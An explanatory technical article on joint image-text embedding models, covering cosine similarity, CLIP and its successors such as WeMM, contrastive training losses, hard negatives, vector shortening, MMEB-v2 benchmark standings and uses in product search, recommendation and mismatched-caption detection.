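# Joint image-text embeddings in search, recommendation and misinformation detection: how they are built, how they fail and how they are abused

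## Placing pictures and words in one space

Joint image-text embeddings are lists of numbers that a machine-learning model computes for pictures and texts, so that a computer can compare a photograph with a sentence directly. Online shops use them to find products from a typed query or a customer's snapshot. Platforms use them to choose what to recommend, and both platforms and researchers use them to flag posts whose picture does not fit the text. A single model can do several of these jobs. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a family of models that serves both search and recommendation across videos, articles and e-commerce in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app.

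### From a picture to a score

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers. This list is called an embedding, or in mathematical terms a vector. Training adjusts the encoders until a picture and a text that belong together get similar embeddings. The shared space is the set of embeddings in which pictures and texts can be compared this way.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, a score from -1 to 1 for how closely they point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the dot product. Then divide by the length of each vector, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

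cosine similarity of *q* and *p* = (*q* · *p*) / (length of *q* × length of *p*)

Suppose a customer types "red running shoes" and the text encoder outputs (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The shop stocks three products, and the image encoder has already computed an embedding of each product's photograph.

| Photograph | Embedding | Length | Dot product with the query | Cosine similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
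| Red running shoe | (5, 12) | 13 | 3×5 + 4×12 = 63 | 63 / (5×13) = 0.97 | 1 |
| Red sandal | (24, 10) | 26 | 3×24 + 4×10 = 112 | 112 / (5×26) = 0.86 | 2 |
| Kettle | (4, -3) | 5 | 3×4 - 4×3 = 0 | 0 / (5×5) = 0 | 3 |

The sandal has the largest dot product only because its vector is long. Dividing by the lengths removes that advantage and puts the running shoe first. Engineers often do the division once, when they store the embedding. In *See the Answer, Learn to Embed*, Cho, Na and colleagues (2026) scale every embedding to length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity. They also encode queries and candidates separately, so the candidates' embeddings can be indexed before any query arrives. Product search depends on this arrangement, called the two-tower model. Real embeddings contain far more than two numbers, and even the smallest WeMM model outputs up to 2,048.

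Cosine similarity depends on how the model learned its embeddings, and a careless choice of training method can make the score meaningless. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear recommendation models that learn from dot products. One common form of training fixes the dot products but leaves the scale of each dimension free. In the shoe example, doubling the first number of the query and halving the first number of every product changes the query to (6, 4), the running shoe to (2.5, 12) and the sandal to (12, 10). The dot products are still 63, 112 and 0, so the model is exactly as good as before by the standard of its training. But the shoe's cosine similarity falls to 0.71 and the sandal's rises to 0.99, so the sandal now ranks first. Steck and colleagues also derive an extreme case in which every item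 has a similarity of zero to every other item.

One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine similarity itself, as the best-known image-text models do. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep ones to have similar problems. The risk is greatest for someone who compares vectors from an existing recommender by cosine without checking what the training optimized.

### Where the shared space came from

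Before 2021, most systems kept image features and text features separate. An image classifier chose from a fixed list of categories, while a text model produced its own features, which could not be compared directly with the image features. Adding a category to the classifier meant labelling more photographs. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's page presenting its model, more than 25,000 workers were needed to annotate the 14 million images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

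Shared spaces already existed in laboratories. In 2013 Richard Socher and co-workers at Stanford trained an image model to map pictures into a space of word vectors, which let it recognise two classes that were absent from its training. DeViSE applied the idea on a larger scale the same year. In 2016 a team at Facebook's AI laboratory trained a model on 30 million Flickr photographs and their titles, descriptions and tags. It matched ImageNet pictures to category names with 11.5% accuracy. ConVIRT, a 2020 model for medical images, used the training objective that OpenAI later adopted.

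OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in January 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that describes CLIP, reports training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each image, CLIP had to pick the text that had accompanied it out of 32,768 random snippets. This is contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together in the shared space and pushes other pairs apart. To sort photographs of dogs and cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and, for each photograph, picks the text that scores higher. Given only the category names, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

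CLIP also had weaknesses that matter to a shop. OpenAI reported that it was only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car. It did poorly at distinguishing car models, aircraft variants and flower species, and it identified 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people.

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text as input, have replaced CLIP at the top of the benchmarks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* CLIP-type models are weak on long descriptions, fine visual detail and how the parts of a scene relate to each other. Because they encode picture and text independently, they cannot easily adapt an embedding to an instruction. They also have no natural way to handle an input that mixes the two, such as a photograph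 of a dress with the words "the same in green". A multimodal language model reads the whole input as one sequence. Zhou and colleagues append a special marker at the end and use the model's internal state at that position as the embedding, so it can draw on every picture and word that came before.

The gain is large but varies by task. In *Lens*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compile scores on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets in which a model has to rank the right candidate first. CLIP averages 37.8%, while VLM2Vec, an early embedding model built on a multimodal language model, averages 62.9%. On questions about pictures, CLIP scores 9.1% and VLM2Vec 49.9%. On retrieval, the task closest to search, CLIP scores 53.0% and VLM2Vec 67.4%.

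Some of this advantage comes from VLM2Vec's training on 20 of the 36 datasets. That cannot explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues reached 63.9% with a multimodal language model that had no embedding training, using a prompt written for each task.

Scores have kept rising since. On the benchmark's second version, which adds video and scanned documents, the largest WeMM model led the ranking in late August 2026 with 80.6. Google's model places audio in the same space as text, images and video (Loher, Twu and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). In *MIEB*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran 50 models on 130 tasks and found no method that was best in every category, so a model that leads one ranking may not suit a given job. Their comparison predates the 2026 models, but anyone choosing an encoder would still do well to test it on their own data.

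### Three uses of one score

A search engine needs similarity scores only to rank products. If every product's similarity to the query dropped by 0.1, the customer would see the same page of results.

Recommendation starts from items that a person has already viewed or bought, so it often compares one picture with another. CLIP's training does not guarantee that such comparisons are reliable. *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains that the training constrains the similarity between pictures and texts, but not the similarity between two pictures or between two texts. Two captions with the same meaning can both be the right distance from a photograph and still be far from each other, just as two houses can each be a kilometre from the station and two kilometres apart. The same is true of two photographs of one product.

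Similarity is also an imperfect measure of interest, since someone who has just bought a kettle rarely wants another. Recommenders therefore use the embedding as one input among several. WeChat uses it to help gather candidates, as a source of features for the model that ranks them, and as an input to the model of each user's history. Zhou and colleagues report notable gains for new and rarely viewed content, which makes sense because an embedding is computed from the item itself and can exist before anyone has clicked on it.

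A system that flags mismatched posts needs a cut-off, a similarity between picture and text below which it flags the post. The absolute score therefore matters, and a cut-off that suits one dataset may not suit another. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, measured CLIP similarities for truthful posts and for out-of-context images, which are genuine pictures that appear with text about something else. On NewsCLIPpings, a collection in which an algorithm had swapped news photographs and captions, the median was 0.27 for truthful pairs and 0.19 for mismatched ones. On VERITE, a smaller annotated set, the medians were 0.31 and 0.24. A cut-off of 0.23, halfway between the NewsCLIPpings medians, would miss at least half of the out-of-context images in VERITE. A raw score also means little on its own, since a similarity of 0.3 sounds low but is typical of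 a correct caption in CLIP.

### How people measure results

Recall@k is the share of relevant items that appear among the first k results. If a shop stocks four suitable shoes and three appear in the first ten results, recall@10 is 75%. When each query has a single right answer, recall@1 is how often that answer comes first. Gemini Embedding 2 scores 62.9% at finding the photograph that belongs to a caption in MSCOCO, a standard test collection.

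The common measure for detectors is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, two mismatched posts and five matched ones form ten pairs with one post of each kind. If a detector scores the mismatched post higher in eight of these pairs, its AUROC is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The other two measures need live users. Click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item appeared, so 30 clicks on 1,000 appearances make 3%. An A/B test gives the new system to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. If the click-through rate is 3.3% with the new system and 3.0% without it, the gain is 0.3 percentage points, or a relative gain of 10%, and a reader has to check which figure a company is quoting.

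### Resemblance and truth

Cosine similarity measures resemblance as the model learned it from its training pairs, not whether a text is true, a picture is authentic or a product is good.

The reason is that CLIP was trained to match each picture with the text that accompanied it on the web, whether or not that text was true. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that web pairs can contain factual errors, and they use another model to correct them in part of their data. Correcting every pair would not fully solve the problem, because much of what makes a caption true is not visible in the picture. A photograph of a flooded street fits "flooding in March" and "flooding in May" equally well.

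The best measurement of this comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose VERITE benchmark contains 338 truthful pairs, 324 out-of-context images and 338 miscaptioned images, in which the text is closely related to the picture but gets a person, date or event wrong. The median picture-text similarity was 0.31 for the truthful pairs and 0.29 for the miscaptioned ones. They also trained a classifier on six similarity scores comparing the picture, the caption and related material from the web. It distinguished truthful pairs from out-of-context images with 81% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 51% for truthful and miscaptioned pairs, and it classified 88% of the miscaptioned pairs as truthful.

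Part of that failure comes from the training data, because the classifier was trained on NewsCLIPpings, which has no miscaptioned examples. The encoders came from CLIP, and a newer model might separate some of these cases. But adding more similarity scores of the same kind would probably not be enough. The false captions resembled the text returned by a web search more closely than the true captions did (median similarity 0.46 against 0.32), so a system that treated agreement with the web as a sign of truth would have favoured the false ones.

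The similarities a model learns can also reflect prejudice. OpenAI tested CLIP with a list of labels that included racial categories and offensive labels such as "criminal" and "animal". The model assigned offensive labels to about 32% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under. Adding the label "child" cut this to about 9%. The photographs and their embeddings were the same in both runs, so the classification depended heavily on which other labels were available.

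In a marketplace, the same limit helps dishonest sellers. A seller of counterfeits who copies a brand's photograph and description gives the encoder the same input as the brand, so the counterfeit listing gets the same embedding and the same similarity to every query.

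## Training the shared space

A model learns what counts as similar from the pairs its developers present as matches and the items they present as mismatches. Most training choices concern the quality of these two groups and how strongly each example should affect the model. Zhou and colleagues document the whole process for WeMM. Tencent, which owns WeChat, trained the model on several hundred million pairs and then on a cleaner set about a tenth of that size.

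### Collecting pairs

The easiest pairs to collect come from web pages, where many pictures already have text beside them. That text often doesn't describe what the picture shows, so Zhou and colleagues add captions that describe the objects, actions and layout. They also make pairs from other tasks. For classification, they pair the picture with the name of its category. For question answering, they pair the picture and question with the answer. A short instruction specifies which kind of match the model should look for, since the same photograph may need to match a category in one task and a caption in another. In a small-scale experiment, leaving out the instructions lowered the average score on MMEB-v2, a benchmark of 78 datasets, from 71.9 to 71.1.

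Developers can also have a language model write the training text. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba first discarded pictures with low resolution or odd proportions, labelled the rest by category, removed those that matched their text poorly and balanced the categories. A multimodal language model then described each picture and used the description to write a training example, such as a search query or a question with a correct answer and a deceptive wrong one.

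More training pairs improve results, but with diminishing returns. Three recent projects are easier to compare because they all started from 9-billion-parameter models in the Qwen3.5 family. *UEmbed* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 3.94 million public pairs and scored 73.2 on the image tasks of MMEB-v2. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) used 51 million and scored 81.1, while Tencent's WeMM used several hundred million and scored 81.9. The projects also differ in method, so data size cannot explain all of the difference in scores. Still, a team with tens of millions of well-chosen pairs can come within a point of Tencent on these tasks, and Xie has released the data and code.

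Marketplaces also train embeddings on their own data, as Taobao did with MOON, which serves its search advertising.

### Choosing the architecture

A developer can train two separate encoders, as OpenAI did for CLIP, or adapt a multimodal language model to encode everything. With separate encoders, a shop that wants a single embedding for a photograph and its title has to combine two finished embeddings, for example by averaging them. A multimodal language model processes both together. One such model, WeMM, can also produce two embeddings in one run. If a video comes before its transcript, a marker after the video gives an embedding of the video alone, and a second marker after the transcript gives an embedding of both.

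This flexibility takes more computing time. The largest CLIP has about 430 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but encoding a typed query uses only the 120 million or so in its text encoder. WeMM comes in sizes of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The arithmetic per token (a word or part of a word) grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest WeMM does about 70 times as much work per query token as CLIP's text encoder. The shop encodes each product once and repeats this only when it changes the model, but it encodes queries all day while customers wait.

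Some newer models write out their reasoning before they produce an embedding, which takes far more computing time. In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) put the time for one such 2-billion-parameter model at 431 days on an Nvidia H200 chip, just to encode the candidates in the text part of a later benchmark, MMEB-v3. An ordinary encoder of the same size finished the whole text part in 1.7 days.

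Cui and colleagues instead use a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Their smaller version uses 3.1 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token and scores 70.4 on MMEB-v2, compared with 63.6 for a conventional model that uses 2.2 billion. This design reduces computation but not memory, since the server still has to hold all 35 billion parameters. They also found that accuracy at matching one picture with another stopped improving after the first 4 of the model's 40 layers. A shop that only needs to find similar photographs may therefore get little benefit from most of the language model.

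*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a small Google model that handles pictures and text with 439 million parameters. A compressed version needs at most 447 MB of memory on a Pixel 11 Pro phone. The model is much weaker than the 2-billion-parameter WeMM, scoring 59.0 on MMEB-v2 against WeMM's 77.9.

The model converts each picture into visual tokens. More tokens preserve more detail but require more computation. When Schechter Vera and colleagues raised the limit from 70 tokens to 280 in an intermediate version of their model, its score on image tasks rose from 50.9 to 55.2. Doubling the limit to 560 left that score unchanged but raised the score on scanned documents from 63.4 to 67.6. A shop might therefore use fewer tokens for ordinary photographs and more for pictures of labels or size charts.

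A company that already has a text index may want to keep its text encoder unchanged so that the stored embeddings stay valid. In *Omni-Embed-Mini*, Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) do this by writing a detailed caption for each picture, taking the existing text model's embedding of that caption and training the new image components to produce the same embedding from the picture. Schechter Vera and colleagues think that freezing a text-only model limits how well it can understand pictures, but their experiment froze the vision encoder instead. Freezing it during one training stage cut the MMEB-v2 score from 52.3 to 48.2.

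### Choosing the loss

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. Contrastive training usually uses a loss called InfoNCE, which treats each example as a multiple-choice question where the model is given a photograph and has to pick the text that belongs to it.

loss = -ln( exp(*s*₊ / τ) / sum of exp(*s* / τ) over all candidates )

Here *s*₊ is the cosine similarity of the right pair, *s* is the similarity of each candidate in turn, including the right one, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose the photograph shows a red running shoe and there are three candidate texts.

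| Text | Similarity | exp(*s* / 0.05) | Probability at τ = 0.05 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red running shoe" (right) | 0.30 | 403.4 | 0.72 | 0.993 |
| "Red sandal" | 0.25 | 148.4 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| "Steel kettle" | 0.10 | 7.4 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is -ln(0.72), or about 0.33. At 0.01, with the same similarities, it is about 0.007. At the lower temperature, a lead of 0.05 is enough to bring the loss close to zero, so the model learns little more from this example.

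The temperature also affects which wrong texts training pushes away hardest, because it pushes each one in proportion to its probability. At a temperature of 1, the sandal and the kettle would have probabilities of 0.34 and 0.30, so training would push them almost equally. At 0.05, it pushes the sandal about 20 times as hard as the kettle, and at 0.01 it pushes practically only the sandal.

A low temperature therefore teaches the model fine distinctions, but it also makes errors in the data more harmful. If the sandal's similarity were 0.35 instead of 0.25, the loss would be 1.3 at a temperature of 0.05 and 5.0 at 0.01. The larger loss is useful if the photograph shows a running shoe, but if it shows a sandal and was paired with the wrong caption, the loss pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

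Many developers, including Zhou and colleagues, let the model adjust the temperature during training. When Cui and colleagues varied their settings one at a time, the score was most sensitive to the temperature and least to the batch size, the number of examples the model processes together. They were adapting a model that could already process pictures and text, so their result may not apply to training from scratch. Shanbhogue and colleagues, who developed Google's Gemini Embedding 2, found that large batches helped in the first stage of its training, when the pairs were noisy.

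SigLIP, a 2023 model from Google, replaces the multiple-choice question with many yes-or-no questions. For every picture and every text in the batch, it asks whether the two belong together. A batch of 32,768 pairs contains more than a billion such combinations, of which 32,768 are matches. Each combination has its own loss:

loss of a matching pair = ln(1 + exp(-(*t* × *s* + *b*)))

loss of a mismatched pair = ln(1 + exp(*t* × *s* + *b*))

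The multiplier *t* plays the same role as 1/τ, and *b* is an offset that the model also learns. With *t* = 20 and *b* = -5, the losses for the running shoe, the sandal and the kettle are 0.31, 0.69 and 0.05, which add up to 1.05. If all three similarities rise by 0.1, the InfoNCE loss stays the same, because it depends only on the differences between them. The SigLIP total rises to 2.49, because the two wrong pairs now have higher similarities, which increases their losses by more than the correct pair's loss falls.

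This difference matters for anyone who needs a cut-off, such as a platform that flags mismatched posts. SigLIP's loss makes the absolute score meaningful, though only relative to the mixture of pairs in its training batches. For the same purpose, Schechter Vera and colleagues keep InfoNCE and add small penalties on the similarities. SigLIP's loss also suits large training runs, because a computer can calculate each pair's loss without first adding up the scores of all the other candidates. Kurpath and colleagues still use a version of it in 2026.

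### Choosing negatives

The wrong captions used in training, called negatives, usually come from the same batch as the photograph. In a batch of 1,000 photographs and their captions, each photograph has one right caption and 999 negatives, which don't have to be collected separately.

Most of the wrong candidates in a batch are too easy to rule out. If the batch mixes shoes, street scenes and scanned invoices, the model can reject nearly every one by its general type. Zhou and colleagues therefore fill each batch from a single dataset, so that the model has to tell shoes from other shoes. This had the largest effect of the three design choices they tested. With mixed batches, the MMEB-v2 average fell from 71.9 to 68.5. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which describes a family of models for text, images, video and audio, also uses batches from one kind of source.

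Developers then add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. For text, Zhou and colleagues have a language model write plausible but incorrect alternatives. For pictures and videos, they use an earlier version of WeMM to find similar but incorrect items in the training data. Song and colleagues use Alibaba's finished model for this search, which saves a smaller team from having to train its own.

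The danger is that some of these items are correct. Suppose that, in the shoe example, a second listing of the same product replaces the sandal, with the caption "running shoe in red" and a similarity of 0.30. At a temperature of 0.05, the original caption's probability is then only 0.50, and the loss is 0.70. The model can lower the loss only by finding some difference between two good descriptions, perhaps the word order or a seller's usual phrasing. If training leaves out the second caption, the loss is 0.02.

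WeMM's training leaves out a candidate if its embedding is nearly identical to the right answer's, or if it belongs to a query nearly identical to the current one. Without this masking, the average MMEB-v2 score fell by 0.5 points and the score on image tasks by 0.8. Google's two models mask only exact duplicates, so they would not mask the second shoe caption.

Li and colleagues instead ignore any item in the batch whose similarity to the query is more than 0.1 above that of the right answer, reasoning that such an item is probably also correct. But this rule also ignores the model's worst mistakes, which are wrong items it scores far above the right answer. Under WeMM's rule, a model that cannot yet tell a red shoe from a maroon one may mask the maroon shoe and never learn the difference. A shop can avoid both problems for its own products by masking listings that share a product number,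 if its product numbers are reliable.

Developers disagree about whether to use negatives of the same type, for example to push the embeddings of two queries apart. Schechter Vera and colleagues use them to keep queries and targets from settling in separate regions of the shared space. Li and colleagues used them in their first stage but dropped them in the second, because results on high-quality data were better without them.

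### Refining on cleaner data

After the first stage, WeMM trains on the curated set. To build it, Zhou and colleagues first reduced the share of common material. They gave each pair a semantic ID, a short code derived from its embedding, so that similar pairs share parts of their codes. They sorted the embeddings into clusters, subtracted each cluster's centre from its members and sorted the remainders again, until each pair had a three-part code. Pairs with rare codes were then more likely to enter the curated set than pairs whose codes many others shared. Common subjects remain more frequent in the set, but by a smaller margin.

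A multimodal language model then removed mismatched pairs and corrected factual errors in the text. Finally, the team added hard negatives to part of the set.

Some training examples have grades instead of a simple yes or no. For a photograph of a running shoe, another photograph of the same model might get a 3, a similar shoe from another brand a 2 and a pair of laces a 1. Ordinary contrastive training would treat all three as matches. WeMM's training instead compares them two at a time:

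loss for two items = ln(1 + *w* × exp(γ × (similarity of the lower-graded item - similarity of the higher-graded item)))

The weight *w* is the difference between the grades, and γ is a fixed number that controls how sharply the loss changes. Ranking the laces above the same shoe therefore increases the loss more than ranking the other brand above that shoe. Zhou and colleagues consider such grades particularly useful for recommendation, where items can be related to different degrees.

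The last source of guidance is another model. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher). For the shoe photograph, the correct answer alone marks the running shoe as right and the sandal and the kettle as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 also show that the sandal is a much closer match than the kettle. The 9-billion-parameter WeMM is the teacher for the two smaller versions. It had no larger teacher, so the team trained several variants of it and merged their parameters.

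The table shows how the score of the 2-billion-parameter model changed as Zhou and colleagues added one method after another.

| Training so far | Images | Videos | Documents | All of MMEB-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 77.7 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| + the curated set | 78.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| + scores from a reranker | 78.8 | 69.4 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| + distillation | 79.4 | 70.0 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
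| + more visual detail | 79.6 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 77.9 |

Curated data and distillation contributed 0.9 points each. The experiment does not separate the effects of rebalancing, cleaning and hard negatives, so a team that can use only one of them cannot tell from these figures which to choose. Applying the steps in a different order might also have changed how much each contributed.

A reranker is a model that reads a query and a candidate together and gives the pair one relevance score. It is too slow to compare every query with a whole catalogue, but it can help train an embedding model. Training with a reranker added only 0.1 points for WeMM, and Zhou and colleagues restricted it to the few tasks where it reliably helped.

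Li and colleagues got a much larger effect when their 2-billion-parameter model learned from a reranker. Its image retrieval score rose from 72.4 to 78.8, but its image classification score fell from 71.2 to 61.8. They then merged the parameters from before and after this step, which gave the best overall score but lowered the retrieval score to 74.8. A shop that needs only search would probably be better off with the reranker-trained model from before the merge.

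The order of the steps can vary. Schechter Vera and colleagues began with distillation from Gemini Embedding 2 and switched to contrastive training at the end. Contrastive training raised the score to 55.5, whereas more distillation with roughly the same amount of compute left it at 52.3. They conclude that distillation eventually has to stop, because the teacher's embeddings do not suit a student model of a different size.

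### Shortening the vectors

Longer embeddings take more storage and more computation to compare. WeMM's 2-billion-parameter model outputs embeddings of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, an index of 100 million products takes about 820 GB. With 256 numbers per product, it takes about 100 GB.

In an ordinary embedding, the important information could be anywhere, so cutting off the end may do a lot of damage. Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, solves this by computing the loss several times for each example, once with the full embedding and once with each shorter version. The model learns to put the most useful information first. An engineer can then shorten an embedding without running the model again, for example by keeping the first 256 numbers and rescaling the result to length 1.

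With 256 numbers per embedding, the 2-billion-parameter WeMM keeps 98.7% of its full performance on image and video tasks. Retrieval performance drops more than classification performance, especially at 128 numbers or fewer. The smaller EmbeddingGemma 2 loses more. Its MMEB-v2 score falls from 59.0 with 768 numbers to 56.2 with 256 and 45.6 with 128.

These are averages over many tasks. A catalogue with thousands of nearly identical phone cases may lose more, since the right and wrong products differ very little. The safest approach is to compare the full and shortened embeddings on the shop's own queries.

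Storing each number less precisely also saves space. Li and colleagues found that using one byte per number made almost no difference to retrieval. At that precision, the index of 100 million products with 256 numbers each would take up about 26 GB. Using a single bit per number seriously harmed retrieval, especially for shorter embeddings.

### WeMM in use

Public benchmarks may not resemble the work a company needs done, so Tencent also built a test of 26 tasks from WeChat's applications. The 2-billion-parameter WeMM averaged 72.0 on it, compared with 60.9 for Alibaba's model of the same size. This 11.1-point lead is more than twice the 4.7-point gap between the two models on MMEB-v2. On the search tasks, WeMM scored 65.5 and Alibaba's model scored 51.9.

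Part of the reason is probably that Tencent's training data included in-house collections, while Alibaba's model was not trained on WeChat's material. The comparison is therefore better evidence that training on one's own data helps than that WeMM is a better model in general.

Zhou and colleagues also report consistent gains in 14 A/B tests across WeChat's recommendation systems, after which Tencent kept the changes. This is stronger evidence of practical value than benchmark scores because it comes from live users. But they do not report the size of the gains or how many other tests failed, so another company cannot use the result to estimate its own gains.

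### Standings on MMEB-v2

MMEB-v2 has 78 datasets, of which 36 are for images, 18 for videos and 24 for visual documents such as scanned pages and slides. For images and videos, the score is the percentage of queries for which the model ranks the right candidate first. For documents, the score also gives partial credit when the right page ranks second to fifth.

| Model | All | Images | Image retrieval only | Videos | Documents |
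|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMM, 9 billion parameters | 80.6 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 74.3 | 83.3 |
| WeMM, 2 billion | 77.9 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion | 77.8 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| MoEMB, 10 billion in use per token | 72.4 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 56.3 | 82.2 |
| UEmbed, 9 billion | 71.8 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 59.0 | 79.2 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, 439 million | 59.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 | 50.7 | 67.8 |

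Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding led the ranking in January 2026 with 77.8. By late August, the largest WeMM was first with 80.6, ahead of two proprietary models with 80.2 and 80.1. The smallest WeMM had matched Alibaba's January score with a quarter of the parameters.

WeMM may have since lost its lead. *Ovis-Embedding*, dated September 21, reports state-of-the-art results on the benchmark. OpenEmbed followed on December 1 with 81.1 on images and 82.4 on documents, each within a point of WeMM's score. On November 30, Mistral released Clipstral, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that it describes as the strongest at image and video retrieval among open models of up to 4 billion parameters.

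The best comparison with Gemini Embedding 2 comes from 12 other datasets, on which Zhou and colleagues compare their own results with Google's published figures. The largest WeMM model averages 81.7 and Gemini 79.5, with the whole lead coming from video and documents. At finding a photograph from a caption, the task closest to product search, the two are practically tied, with Gemini at 83.8 and WeMM at 83.6.

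Small differences in the overall MMEB-v2 score deserve little weight. Only 12 of the 78 datasets test image retrieval, so a model can climb the ranking by getting better at video or scanned pages. The test has also changed. Li and colleagues used a corrected version of some document datasets and listed RzenEmbed at 72.9 overall and 69.9 on those datasets. Song and colleagues listed what appears to be the same model at 71.1 overall and 34.7 on those datasets. They present UEmbed as the leader among models with public training data, at 71.8, but it would score below RzenEmbed's corrected result.

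Training data can distort the ranking too. Cui and colleagues argue that many leading models train on outside data that imitates the format of the tests, which inflates their scores. Their own models use only the benchmark's public training data and score lower, so they have an interest in the argument. But Schechter Vera and colleagues, worried about the same problem, left out of their comparisons any model that had trained on more than a quarter of the test data.

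The underlying language model also matters. Cho and colleagues compare their method only with others built on the same older Qwen2-VL models. At the larger model size, their method scores 70.4, which is 0.7 points above the next best. WeMM scores 80.6, but much of that gap may come from its newer base model and much larger training set.

### How training goes wrong

Some captions do not describe their pictures. If thousands of product photographs carry the text "new season, free delivery", training pulls them all towards the same point, whatever they show. Most such captions are careless, but an attacker can also plant misleading pairs. Methods that concentrate on difficult examples make the problem worse because they cannot distinguish a wrong caption from a difficult example. Schechter Vera and colleagues dropped such a method from their previous model for this reason.

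A model with this fault may still recognise the general subject of a picture, so an easy test will not reveal the fault. A better test gives the model two descriptions of a photograph that differ in one visible detail, such as "blue shirt with long sleeves" and "blue shirt with short sleeves", and counts how often the accurate one scores higher. Reading a few hundred training pairs also shows directly how many captions are useless.

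When training treats matching items as negatives, the model learns to exaggerate the differences between them and gives two listings of the same product too low a similarity. A shop can check for this by collecting pairs of photographs that show the same product and counting how often a different product scores higher. Classification tasks are also sensitive to this error, since many pictures in a batch may share one label. Li and colleagues avoid it there by using as negatives only labels known to be wrong for the picture.

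The same error can occur in the test. If five listings show the same red shoe and the answer key accepts only one, a perfect model will have a recall@1 of about 20%. Checking which results the model ranked first can show whether a low score comes from the model or the answer key. Incomplete answer keys may explain part of the low scores on MSCOCO, where even the largest WeMM ranks the expected photograph first for only 64.6% of captions. A short caption such as "a man riding a wave" can fit several photographs equally well.

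Over-representation of common items is the easiest fault to miss, because the test queries often have the same imbalance as the training data. Suppose 90 of 100 test queries are for popular products and 10 are for rare ones, and the model finds the right item for 81 of the popular queries and 3 of the rare ones. Overall recall is 84%, but it is 90% for popular products and only 30% for rare ones. Averaging the two groups equally gives 60%. A shop that sells many unusual items should therefore report recall separately for common and rare categories, and include enough rare-item queries in the test to measure that group.

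## Building product search

A shop that applies an off-the-shelf encoder to its catalogue gets a search engine that works, but not well. In *Multimodal semantic retrieval for product search*, Liu and Lopez Ramos (2025) used a CLIP model that had never trained on shopping data to search 3.4 million products at Amazon for 38,268 queries. On average, its first 100 results contained 46% of the products that customers had bought. A small text-only model that Amazon had trained on queries and purchases reached 78.1%.

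Apart from the difference in training, CLIP compared the query with photographs, while the other model compared it with product text. The two models shared only 15 of their 100 results on average. The results that only CLIP returned included about a tenth of the purchases, so the photographs do contain something that the text search missed.

### Adapting the model to the catalogue and the customers

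In *DashCLIP*, Gurjar, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how they adapted BLIP, an open image-text model, in two stages at DoorDash, an American delivery company that sells groceries, medicine and electronics as well as restaurant meals. They continued BLIP's training on the photographs and titles of about 400,000 products, keeping the first eight layers of each encoder fixed so that the model would not overfit to this fairly small collection. They left out the longer product texts, which were often missing or read like advertisements.

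This stage teaches the model what the shop's products look like and how sellers name them, but not what customers type. In the second stage, DoorDash therefore trained a separate query encoder, using a contrastive loss that pulled each product towards a relevant query and pushed it away from ten others. For a bag of spinach, "spinach" is highly relevant and "arugula" only moderately, so "arugula" can serve as a hard negative. Other queries from the same batch were unreliable negatives, because many queries can suit one product.

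Customers mostly click on products near the top of the page, so the clicks that many shops treat as a sign of relevance also reflect how the products were ranked. Gurjar and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 600,000 human relevance labels, checked it on another 100,000, and used it to label 32 million pairs of queries and products, enough to cover more than 99% of DoorDash's searches.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to predict whether a product was highly relevant, moderately relevant or irrelevant to a query. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a label's cases the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label, rose from 0.476 with the original BLIP to 0.671 with DashCLIP. The share of highly relevant pairs it found rose from 6% to 47%. The test labels came from the same dataset as the training labels,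 so part of the gain may come from matching GPT-3.5's labelling patterns rather than from judging relevance better. DoorDash has used the embeddings to rank advertisements but left their use in search retrieval to future work.

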